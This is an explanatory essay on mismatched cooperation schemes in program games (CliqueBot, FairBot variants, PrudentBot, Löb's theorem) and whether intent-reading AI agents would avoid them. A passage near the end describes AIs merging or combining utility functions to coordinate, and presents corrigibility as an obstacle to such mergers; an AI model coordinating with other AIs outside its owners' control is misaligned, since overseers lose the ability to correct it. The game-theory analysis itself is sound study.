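# Mismatched cooperation schemes between AI agents, and whether reading intent would overcome them

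## What is a mismatch between two cooperative agents?

A scheme mismatch is a failure of cooperation between two agents that would each cooperate with a cooperator. Each agent tests the other before cooperating, at least one fails the other's test, and both defect, usually because they check for the same thing in different ways. The problem comes from open-source game theory, which studies players who can read each other's inner workings. These players are mostly small computer programs, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the same models to human institutions, such as a company that reads another company's bylaws. The models may also come to fit AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of different owners. Whether agents far more capable than these programs would still fail in this way is disputed.

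### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-shot version the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Defecting then gives a player more whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

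In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's text and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard studied this setting in the 1980s. Tennenholtz (2004) named its central concept in *Program Equilibrium* and traced the idea to John von Neumann, who had explained that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. It is easy to make software this open. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written much of the later theory, gave the example of a charity that uses an AI system to manage its donations and publishes the system's code (interviewed in Filan, 2026, *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety).

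A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs where neither player can gain by switching programs alone. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium with a payoff of 1 each, because a player who switches to any other program still gets at most 1. If both programs always cooperate, they are not in equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by switching to a program that always defects. For cooperation to hold, each program must make its cooperation depend on the other program. Such a program is called a conditional cooperator, and the test it uses to decide whether to cooperate is its cooperation scheme.

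### Three cooperation schemes

The oldest scheme compares texts. The program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise it defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate with each other. If either player submits a different program instead, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair of copies is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects on it, because it cooperates only with its own copies and they cooperate too.

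Text comparison can support unequal bargains as well as equal ones. Suppose the agreed text tells one player to always cooperate and the other to cooperate 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player still does better by keeping to the text, because any departure triggers defection and yields at most 1. Tennenholtz proved more generally that a program equilibrium can deliver any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

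The proof-based FairBot responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It too is unexploitable, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first, which looks as though it would make both give up and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists tackle this question without hints, and that all of them, including himself, got it wrong at first.

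The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a system of formal arithmetic can prove that if a particular statement has a proof, then it is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. This is surprising, because "if it has a proof, it is true" seems harmless to prove about any statement. Critch illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

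If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, both searches will find it and both programs will cooperate, which makes the statement true. This implication can itself be proved in arithmetic from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. The searches find it, and the FairBots cooperate. A variant from Critch and colleagues needs less logic. It searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the opponent will cooperate too. Against an exact copy, the two halves of that sentence are the same, so the proof is trivial.

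A FairBot that searches through all possible proofs might never stop, so Critch studied a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, and argued that two copies cooperate if that length is large enough. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists two related open problems: finding an explicit threshold for the length, and checking that a specific proof system meets a condition Critch's theorem requires.

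The ε-grounded FairBot uses simulation instead of proof. If a program simply ran its opponent and copied the result, two such programs would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two copies meet, they simulate each other in a chain that ends when the ε case comes up and a program cooperates. Each program above it copies that result, so both players cooperate. With ε at 0.05, a chain takes about twenty runs on average.

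Against an opponent that always defects, this program still cooperates 5% of the time, so the defector averages 1.2, which is more than 1 but far less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. But the scheme can also deal with opponents that nobody can prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove things about but which another program can still run.

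### One extra space

Suppose two designers both want mutual cooperation, know the theory and choose CliqueBot. They type it separately, and one of them leaves an extra space. Each program compares the other's text with its own, finds the one-character difference and defects. Each designer gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would have given them.

The space is irrelevant to how the game should go, and many equally trivial differences have the same effect. Critch notes that a comment in the code is enough, as is writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of a designer who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect".

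Neither program was written to exploit the other, and neither could have done so. The pair is also not a program equilibrium, because each designer would gain 2 by submitting the other's exact text. But if both designers switch at once, they only trade texts, and the texts still differ by that space.

Mutual defection is not always a scheme mismatch. When CliqueBot or the proof-based FairBot defects on a program that always defects, it is working as intended, because the opponent is not a conditional cooperator. Identical programs can also be mismatched. Two identical FairBots whose proof searches stop too early will defect on each other, although both would have cooperated if they had searched for longer. The more familiar mismatches are between different programs. CliqueBot is the extreme case, since it defects on every program outside its clique, including both versions of FairBot. Oesterheld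 (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, calls CliqueBot's equilibrium "brittle" for this reason.

### Test, behaviour and purpose

We can describe a program such as CliqueBot at three levels. Its formal test is the condition written in its code, which for CliqueBot is that the opponent's code is identical to its own. Its behaviour is what it does against each possible opponent. Its purpose, or intent, is what it is evidently meant to achieve. The table below shows how the three schemes behave against four opponents, assuming that the proof-based FairBot can search far enough to find the proofs it needs.

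| Opponent | CliqueBot | Proof-based FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact copy | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Its copy with an extra space | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| A program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| A program that always defects | defects | defects | defects, except with probability ε |

The tests in the three columns have nothing in common, and the behaviours overlap only in part, but the purpose in every column is to reach 3 each with an opponent that will cooperate, without giving much to one that won't.

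Much of the work that followed CliqueBot compares programs by their behaviour instead of their text. Cooper and colleagues say the advantage of simulation is that two programs that act the same get the same treatment. But this does not solve the problem for two differently worded CliqueBots. Levine writes that CliqueBot turns away agents that are "functionally identical" to it and merely formatted differently. Filan raised a difficulty with that description in his interview. Strictly, CliqueBot and its reworded twin are not functionally identical, because each cooperates with its own text and defects on the other's. They treat every other program alike, but differ on these two. A judge who looked only at behaviour would therefore have to call them different programs that defect on each other, even though they have exactly the same purpose.

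Levine discusses the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for describing and predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals and beliefs. He thinks the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, but agrees with the sceptics that a calculator or a compiler has no goals apart from those of the people who use it. CliqueBot, which is two lines of code, is like the calculator, and its purpose is the one its designer had. The code is evidence of that purpose, because a designer who meant always to defect would have no use for a comparison whose only effect is to allow cooperation.

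Such evidence can mislead. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code as a sign of cooperativeness. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway. A program can also behave differently from its plain and sincere purpose. Critch and colleagues define a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies with a long enough search defect on each other, even though the rule seems to give strangers the benefit of the doubt. The argument is the same one that shows two FairBots cooperate, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

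The dispute is over which of these levels capable agents would act on. Two conditional cooperators can share a purpose yet fail each other's formal tests and so defect. On one view, an agent able to understand the other's program would see the shared purpose, disregard the accidental extra space and cooperate. Mismatch would then be an artefact of models whose agents are too simple to understand each other's programs. On the opposing view, an agent might fully understand the other's purpose and still not act on it, because it demands proof, fears exploitation, holds a different norm about whom to cooperate with, or cannot be sure that the program it is reading controls the other agent.

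### Reading during play and reasoning before it

Understanding can enter a program game either during play or before it. Critch and colleagues formally separate the base game, in which the programs read each other and act, from a higher-level game, in which the designers choose which programs to send. Reading during play is limited to what a program's code can do with the text it receives. Reasoning before play is done by the designer, who can guess what others will submit, foresee how the programs' tests will interact, and perhaps talk to the other designer.

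CliqueBot does almost no reading during play. It works because its designers settled on a single text beforehand. Oesterheld pointed out that designers can sometimes do this by just talking, but that it becomes very difficult when people write their programs independently, at different times and for more complicated tasks. Barasz and colleagues considered giving CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept. They found this inelegant, since all the relevant reasoning would still take place outside the system, and they wanted agents that could work out for themselves whether an opponent was worth cooperating with. The FairBots go some way towards that, since they work out during play what an opponent will do, but their designers fixed in advance which answers were acceptable.

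Foresight can be a limited remedy for the extra-space problem when the program itself stays simple. A careful designer might have CliqueBot strip all spaces from both texts before comparing them, and two programs with this change would cooperate despite a stray space. But a modified CliqueBot and an ordinary one would both defect, because the stripping instruction makes their texts different.

A rigid program applies a fixed test and cannot take account of the other agent's purpose during play. An intent reader decides by interpreting what the other agent is for and how it is likely to act. An AI system could be in either position. It might write a rigid program, submit it and have no further say, or it might itself be the program that reads, as when a language model acts on a prompt its owner has written. In the first role, even a very intelligent system that submits plain CliqueBot gets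 a payoff of 1 when the other program's text has an extra space, however well it understands what the other designer meant.

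## Can an agent that reads intent cooperate with one that follows a fixed rule?

An agent that reads intent can use its understanding in at least two ways. A behaviour reader cooperates if it predicts that the other program will cooperate with it. A purpose reader cooperates with any program that is evidently meant to cooperate conditionally, whatever that program is about to do. Either could be a language model that receives the other program's text and must answer "cooperate" or "defect". To give intent reading its best chance, suppose that both readers understand everything they read, and that the text really is the program they face.

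### Predicting what a fixed rule will do

A behaviour reader that meets CliqueBot can see that its designer wanted mutual cooperation and used text comparison as a crude way to get it. It can also see that CliqueBot will find a difference between their texts and defect. So the reader defects too, and each side gets 1. Understanding CliqueBot saves the reader from cooperating and getting 0, but it can't get the reader the 3 for mutual cooperation, because CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

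Howard and McAfee each invented a version of CliqueBot. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, points out that Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee gave his as a formula in recursion theory, a branch of mathematical logic. The two programs would therefore have defected on each other, even though either man could have recognised the other's idea.

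The proof-based FairBot looks like a better partner. LaVictoire and colleagues show that it cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with versions that use a different proof system, as long as the two systems have enough in common. Oesterheld proved in his 2022 note that it also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, which doesn't use proofs. But in each case the opponent is a short program with a simple structure, and a behaviour reader may not be.

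FairBot needs a proof, within its length budget, that the intent-reading agent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be enough for a trivial case, proving that a program that always defects will defect. A large neural network, however, carries out billions of arithmetic operations for each word it produces, and unless someone finds a shortcut, a proof about its answer has to include them all. If the network also picks its words partly at random, it may not be certain to cooperate, in which case FairBot cannot prove that it will. Critch and colleagues also describe a more forgiving FairBot, which cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, but this version still needs a proof about the network.

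Short programs can also be hard to prove things about. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that plays its own copy and searches, up to a fixed length, for a proof that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, so the proof would have established something false, which a sound proof system cannot do. The search therefore fails and the program defects. This argument is enough to convince a human reader that the program will defect, but no proof of that exists within the program's own length limit.

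FairBot can also fail to cooperate with an opponent that plainly means to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular program, which it tries to identify by a proof search. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. But FairBot needs a proof that the search fails, and whether one fits into its budget depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If none fits, FairBot defects, even though any competent reader of the opponent's code could see that it will cooperate.

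When a behaviour reader meets FairBot, it has to judge whether FairBot will find a proof that the reader will cooperate. If it correctly concludes that no such proof fits FairBot's budget, it expects FairBot to defect and so defects as well. Each gets 1, even though neither has misunderstood the other. If the reader's designer had submitted a second FairBot instead, both would have got 3, so intent reading has created a mismatch here that the simpler program would have avoided.

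An agent that reads intent can cooperate with FairBot by first running FairBot's own search, cooperating at once if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, and using its judgement only if the search fails. Critch proved that any two programs that cooperate whenever they find such a proof will cooperate with each other, if their budgets are large enough. The theorem puts no condition on what a program does after a failed search, so the rest of the agent can be a network that nobody knows how to analyse. The repair is partial because it works only if FairBot's designer allowed for opponents like this. In Critch's theorem, each program's budget includes an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's text, and the full text of a large network is very long.

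The ε-grounded FairBot can run the reader, so it doesn't have to prove anything about it. If the reader cooperates, so does the FairBot, and each gets 3. With ε at 0.05, a reader that defects averages 1.2, like any other defector, and the FairBot averages 0.95.

Cooperation is possible here, but it depends on the question the intent-reading agent asks. "Will this program cooperate with me?" has no settled answer, because an agent that expects cooperation will cooperate and have it returned, while one that expects defection will defect and nearly always have that returned. The answer to "If I cooperate, will it cooperate?" is clearly yes. An agent that asks this second question is an informal version of the FairBot variant that looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Oesterheld showed that this variant cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot by a very short argument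 that doesn't need Löb's theorem.

Running the reader also works when the reader is slightly erratic. Suppose the reader means to cooperate but one run in ten accidentally produces "defect", and the FairBot copies a separate run from the one that decides the reader's real move. Both then cooperate about 81% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of about 2.9.

### Cooperating on purpose alone

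The purpose reader cooperates with CliqueBot without predicting its move, because it sees that CliqueBot exists to cooperate with cooperators. CliqueBot defects because the two texts differ. The purpose reader gets 0 and CliqueBot gets 5, the highest payoff in the game. A proof-based FairBot that finds no proof that the purpose reader will cooperate also defects and gets 5.

The table gives the results for both readers, with the reader's payoff first. The figures are derived from the two rules, not taken from a published result. Where a cell has two outcomes, both are consistent with the reader's rule.

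| Opponent | Behaviour reader | Purpose reader |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Proof-based FairBot that finds no proof | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| ε-grounded FairBot (ε = 0.05) | 3, 3 or 1.2, 0.95 | 3, 3 |
| Its own copy | 3, 3 or 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

CliqueBot earns more against a purpose reader than against a copy of itself, so a designer who expects to meet purpose readers does best by submitting a program too rigid to recognise them. Two purpose readers are therefore not a program equilibrium, because either designer could gain 2 by switching to CliqueBot.

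CliqueBot's designer may not have wanted this, but a designer who did could easily arrange it by adding a long random comment to CliqueBot. The program would still compare texts, and its evident purpose would still be conditional cooperation, but nobody else would ever submit the same text, so in practice it would always defect. Once there are purpose readers, a text comparison is therefore no longer good evidence that its designer meant to cooperate.

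The CliqueBots' advantage grows as they become more common. Suppose a share *x* of a population submits the same CliqueBot, everyone else is a purpose reader, and agents meet at random. The CliqueBots average 3*x* + 5(1 − *x*) and the purpose readers average 3(1 − *x*), so the CliqueBots are ahead by 2 + *x*. If the more successful programs spread, the purpose readers die out. Behaviour readers do better if they manage to cooperate with each other. They average 3 − 2*x* and the CliqueBots 1 + 2*x*, so whichever group is in the majority comes out ahead.

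Duclaux and colleagues studied populations of this kind with eight programs, none of them a purpose reader, and found that cooperation depended on including some strict programs. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, each player submitted the proof-based FairBot at least one time in nine, and no other program appeared in all of these equilibria. Defectors could invade a population of programs that always cooperate. In a population of FairBots, none of the eight programs could earn more than FairBot.

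Less extreme forms of trust can have the same weakness. Critch and colleagues considered a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They conjectured that the proof-based FairBot would defect against this program while the program cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. They noted that although swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program's text into the other's, the words are not swapped inside the proof checker that both programs use, so an argument from symmetry doesn't work.

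Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by designing a proof system that treats the two actions as interchangeable labels. Swapping the labels in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns the statement one program is trying to prove into the statement the other is trying to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates while the opponent defected, which is impossible in a sound system, so both must fail. FairBot then defects because it has no proof of cooperation, and the trusting program cooperates because it has no proof of defection. At the payoffs used here, FairBot gets 5 and the trusting program gets 0, however long they search. Duclaux and colleagues also checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

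### "I cooperate if you do"

Two behaviour readers don't need to compare texts or find a proof, but they may still both defect. If both expect cooperation, both cooperate, and if both expect defection, both defect. Their expectations are correct in either case. Even perfect understanding doesn't determine which outcome occurs, because the only thing to understand about either agent is that it does whatever it expects the other to do.

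The rule "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates" does not favour mutual cooperation over mutual defection, because swapping the two actions gives "defect if and only if the other defects", which is logically the same rule. Barasz and colleagues mention an earlier method that looked for combinations of moves that fit every program's condition. They objected that many interesting cases have several such combinations and others have none. For example, there is none when one program matches its opponent's move and the other does the opposite of its opponent's move.

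An argument for cooperation between exact copies dates to the 1960s, when Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Howard compared the players to two good students who do the same sum and must get the same answer. Whatever one player decides, the other will decide too, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better. Douglas Hofstadter named this "superrationality" and thought players only needed to know that they had similar minds, a claim that Barasz and colleagues call controversial. The argument is much weaker for two readers with different designs, since they might not reason alike. Even two copies of a language model can give different answers if they choose their words at random.

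The proof-based FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot avoid the tie because their designers built an asymmetry into them. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, so Löb's theorem can lead it only to cooperation. The program that looks for a proof of defection has the opposite asymmetry, so it defects against its copy.

The asymmetry in the ε-grounded FairBot is its small chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent, which ends every chain of simulations. If it instead had a small chance of defecting without simulating its opponent, two copies would always defect. So the designer of each program built in a wish for mutual cooperation, by choosing either which action needs a proof or which action ends the chain.

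A behaviour reader has no such device, but it could reason directly from what the designers wanted. It would work out which pairs of moves are consistent with both programs. If only one pair were, it would play its part in that pair. If more than one were, it would consider what the programs are for. Two designers who each wrote "cooperate if the other does" added the condition to avoid getting 0, not because they would be content with 1 each. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these programs, but only mutual cooperation serves the designers' purposes, so the reader would cooperate. At least one language model has broken a tie of this kind by appealing to what the programs' designers intended.

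Using purpose only to break ties is much safer than following the purpose reader's rule. CliqueBot will defect whatever the reader does, so there is no tie, and the reader defects and gets a payoff of 1. The same happens with a FairBot that cannot find a proof. With the ε-grounded FairBot, mutual cooperation is one of the consistent outcomes, so the reader picks it.

But the tie-break only works if the other reader breaks ties in the same way. Critch reports that some people, when asked what two FairBots do, answer that "it would be better to cooperate, so they will", and he calls this argument invalid. It is invalid for FairBots, because nothing in their code refers to what would be better, but it correctly describes how two readers that break ties by purpose decide. A more cautious reader might treat an unsettled prediction as a reason to defect. If the reader that breaks ties by purpose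 recognises this, it defects too, and both get 1, even though both are conditional cooperators and each understands the other. If it doesn't recognise this, it cooperates and gets 0.

When a behaviour reader meets a purpose reader, both cooperate and each gets 3. The purpose reader's cooperation doesn't depend on any prediction, so the behaviour reader has no tie to break: it can see that the purpose reader will cooperate, and it cooperates in return. The purpose reader's willingness to cooperate without a prediction makes this possible, though the same willingness loses it many points against CliqueBot.

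Critch and colleagues also sketch how two institutions could reach the cooperative outcome by agreement. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and find that each institution will cooperate once it concludes that the other will. They then sign a document stating that the document itself, together with the inspection records, is good evidence that both will cooperate. Nobody enforces the document. The members of each institution read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and therefore cooperate, which makes the document true. This reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments are valid. Their paper leaves open whether the theorem has a proof as simple as the document's reasoning.

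Two AI readers could presumably exchange a statement of the same kind. Critch and colleagues think their results may extend to agents that don't reason by formal proof, provided the agents can derive beliefs from other beliefs and can represent those derivations and the resources they require. They regard these abilities as part of general intelligence. They also warn that greater transparency could end cooperation between institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure it will defect. Each may become confident that the other will defect, and both will then do so.

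### Would capable agents run rigid programs at all?

One reply is that capable agents wouldn't run programs like CliqueBot and FairBot, which cause much of the trouble so far. When Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, he already thought CliqueBot's equilibrium "unlikely to be realized in practice". Programs may also have used fixed tests because it used to be hard to write a program that understands another program, and an agent that reads code well has less need of such tests. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code proved so unreliable in a 2013 tournament of such programs that the best-placed entries ignored their opponents' code.

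The reply holds only if both sides have given up their rigid programs. If only one side has, mutual cooperation still depends on the rigid side's rule, and CliqueBot's rule makes it impossible. The reply also requires that a capable agent be free to change the program that plays on its behalf. Critch and colleagues argue that self-modifying software could adopt a cooperative rule and reveal the change before play, and a designer could choose a better program from the start. But an agent's owner might prefer a short fixed program for an important decision, because the owner can check in advance what it will do.

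The most doubtful assumption is that rigid programs have no advantages. CliqueBot gets a payoff of 5 against a purpose reader, and FairBots cooperate with opponents they can prove will cooperate. Critch and colleagues list rewarding verifiable cooperation among FairBot's good properties, and note that FairBot gives nothing to an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, however cooperative that opponent may be. A capable agent that expects to meet many FairBots therefore has a good reason to send a short, provable program in its place. If that program is itself a FairBot, it will defect on any reader it cannot analyse.

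## Would capable designers avoid mismatched schemes from the start?

A capable designer, or an AI agent that writes its own program, could foresee that others will choose different schemes and pick one that works with most of them instead of submitting CliqueBot. If nearly every designer did so, two conditional cooperators would rarely defect on each other, even if no program could read intent during play. Scheme mismatch would then be mostly an artifact of the simple models in which theorists first found it.

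### Reasons to expect tolerant programs

The simplest reason is that tolerant programs tend to score higher. If a fifth of all programs are copies of one CliqueBot and the rest are proof-based FairBots, a FairBot averages 2.6 and a CliqueBot averages 1.4. A designer who doesn't know what others have submitted should therefore prefer FairBot, unless copies of the same CliqueBot make up more than half of the population. If designers copy whichever program scores highest, the gap grows, much as in the population simulations where cooperative programs take over.

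Filan noted in his interview with Oesterheld that a program also benefits from being easy to analyse when others rely on proofs. He liked the idea of stacking schemes, so that a program first looks for a proof of cooperation and simulates its opponent only if the search fails. This lets a designer who can't tell which scheme the other side will use try more than one.

Designers can also agree beforehand to submit the same CliqueBot. The agreement needs no enforcement, because two copies are a program equilibrium. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player who promises to cooperate still gains by defecting. The designers can send each other the exact text, so that a stray space doesn't make their programs differ.

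It also helps if the designers take turns. Oesterheld noted in the interview that even a program that runs its opponent and copies the result, with no ε, works if one designer submits it first and the other then responds. The second designer can see that a program that cooperates will earn 3 and one that defects will earn 1.

With an established convention, designers might not even need to talk. Drivers don't negotiate over which side of the road to use, and designers might likewise submit the program everyone expects.

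Some writers hold the broader view that advanced AIs will cooperate with each other easily. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, which takes effort to bargain and enforce contracts, or they can merge, which makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) predicts more generally that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions, the numerical measures of what each one wants.

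Two AIs that have merged can't have mismatched schemes. But neither post is about program games, and neither claims that designers who work separately will choose compatible programs. The 2019 post even describes a similar obstacle. Some developers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way, so a safety feature that one owner chose could prevent a merger that both AIs want.

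### What Oesterheld proved about compatibility

The best evidence that mismatch is avoidable is a theorem about four programs in Oesterheld's 2022 note. Three have appeared already: the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and the variant that looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. The fourth is PrudentBot, designed by Barasz and colleagues, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Against a program that always cooperates, the second proof doesn't exist, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5 where FairBot would get 3.

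Oesterheld showed that any two of these four programs cooperate, and that each pair is a program equilibrium. A designer who picks one of them doesn't need to know which of the four the other designer picked. Designers using CliqueBot have to agree on every character of the program, whereas these designers only have to choose from the same family, which includes schemes as different as proof and simulation.

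The proof that the two FairBots cooperate shows how schemes this different can be compatible. If there were a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based one, the proof-based FairBot would find it and cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so it would cooperate too. So if it is provable that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Oesterheld explains the result by saying that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself.

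The theorem holds under three conditions. First, ε must be small enough that always defecting against the ε-grounded FairBot isn't worthwhile. Oesterheld gives a lone defector a payoff of 4, which makes the limit two-thirds. With the payoff of 5 used here, a defector averages 1 + 4ε, so ε can be at most one-half. A sensible designer would choose an ε well below either limit.

The second condition is that the proof-based programs can search through all possible proofs, which no real program can do. Oesterheld says this limitation matters little for his purpose, because Critch had already shown that FairBot still cooperates with its copy when its search has a limit. He adds that the details matter more for PrudentBot, where they raise open problems.

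Before it cooperates, the original PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent will defect against a program that always defects. The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with every opponent with at least probability ε. The original PrudentBot therefore defects on it, so the two programs are mismatched even though their designers built both to cooperate robustly. Oesterheld fixed this by changing PrudentBot to require only a proof that the opponent defects against the constant defector with at least some probability θ. This version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is no higher than 1 − ε.

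If one designer sets ε to 0.05 and the other sets θ to 0.95, both programs get 3. If the second designer chooses 0.96 instead, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.2, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.95. Both numbers are reasonable, and both designers may know the theory well, but a difference of one percentage point prevents cooperation, as a space did between the two CliqueBots. Oesterheld could choose a suitable θ because he knew about the ε-grounded FairBot. Barasz and colleagues could not have allowed for that program, because they published PrudentBot four years before he proposed it.

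To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to assume that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradictions, which arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore runs its second search in a stronger system that includes this assumption. In the interview, Filan observed that designers then also need to coordinate on proof systems, because it is hard for others to prove things about a program that uses too strong a system.

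### How close the model is to practice

Oesterheld told Filan that program games are "quite a literal direct model" of what could happen when different parties deploy AI systems and publish their code. He was more doubtful about present-day examples. Trading algorithms play against each other all the time, but what one gains another usually loses, so their owners keep them secret. In auctions, usually only the seller publishes an algorithm. He thought human institutions were a better comparison, since a country's constitution, or a policy of never negotiating with terrorists, works a little like published code. He took this as some evidence that AI systems could be open to each other in a similar way.

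He also questioned which programs anyone could prove things about in practice, and agreed with Filan that the proofs are best seen as stand-ins for well-founded beliefs that agents have about each other. He expects that designers usually won't see each other's full source code. On this reading, the compatibility theorem shows that tolerant schemes can fit together under ideal conditions, but it doesn't settle whether well-founded beliefs fit together as neatly as proofs do.

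Tournaments offer some evidence about what designers do when they can submit anything they like. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in such tournaments fundamentally don't work. Filan entered one on Manifold, a prediction-market site, for short JavaScript programs. Many of the programs looked for text announcing an intention to cooperate, and defected if they didn't find it. Each person could enter three programs, and the site ran a market on which program would win. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to enter two programs that cooperated with the third and defected on everyone else, then bet on the third.

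The failed entries fit the view that mismatch comes from limited skill, but Filan's plan doesn't, because it shows foresight and still recommends a clique. The incentive to form one was partly peculiar to the tournament, where a program could win by lowering others' scores, whereas the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma reward a player only for its own score. Even so, capable designers choose tolerant programs only when tolerance serves their goals.

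Even designers who want a tolerant program lack an agreed definition of one. Oesterheld said that robustness in this literature is an intuition many people find compelling, but that nobody has turned it into a formal solution concept. When he presented work on the subject at a conference, a game theorist found the omission strange. The intuition is clear when programs differ only by stray spaces in their code, but much less clear for an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. Designers may disagree about whether the missing 5% is harmless or a defection to punish.

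Interactions with more than two players need even closer agreement between designers. A program with two opponents would have to simulate both, and each simulated program would start two more simulations, so the simulations would multiply faster than they ended. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers. Each program stops when it reaches a number below ε on the list, so all the simulations stop together. Filan thought it would be sad if the good results depended on everyone using the same list in the same way, and Oesterheld called this a drawback of the new scheme. The programs still stop if the designers choose slightly different values of ε, but some of the results require them to choose exactly the same value. With a shared list, programs also have to punish any player that uses its own random numbers. A designer who hadn't heard of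 that rule might reasonably assume that private random numbers were allowed.

### Many equilibria and different priors

Choosing a scheme is itself a game between designers, and it has many equilibria. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, analyses the general version, in which several developers each deploy an agent to act on their behalf. Even if the developers agree on how to measure a good overall outcome, several combinations of agents may achieve it, and an agent from one combination may do badly with an agent from another. Clifton gives the example of two AI teams that each train a population of agents to behave fairly. Each population settles into a stable way of playing that is fair by its own standard, but the two ways probably differ, so agents from the two populations may do disastrously when they meet.

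Mutual defection is an equilibrium in the program game, but it isn't hard to leave. A designer who switches from constant defection to the proof-based FairBot loses nothing, and if the other designer also switches, both get 3. Switching to the ε-grounded FairBot loses a little, since it gets 0.95 against a constant defector.

A rigid standard that many people already use is harder to escape. Suppose one CliqueBot text has become widespread, and a designer must choose between submitting it and submitting a FairBot. As before, the CliqueBot text is the better choice if the probability *p* that the other player submits it is above one-half, and no program can get both groups to cooperate with it.

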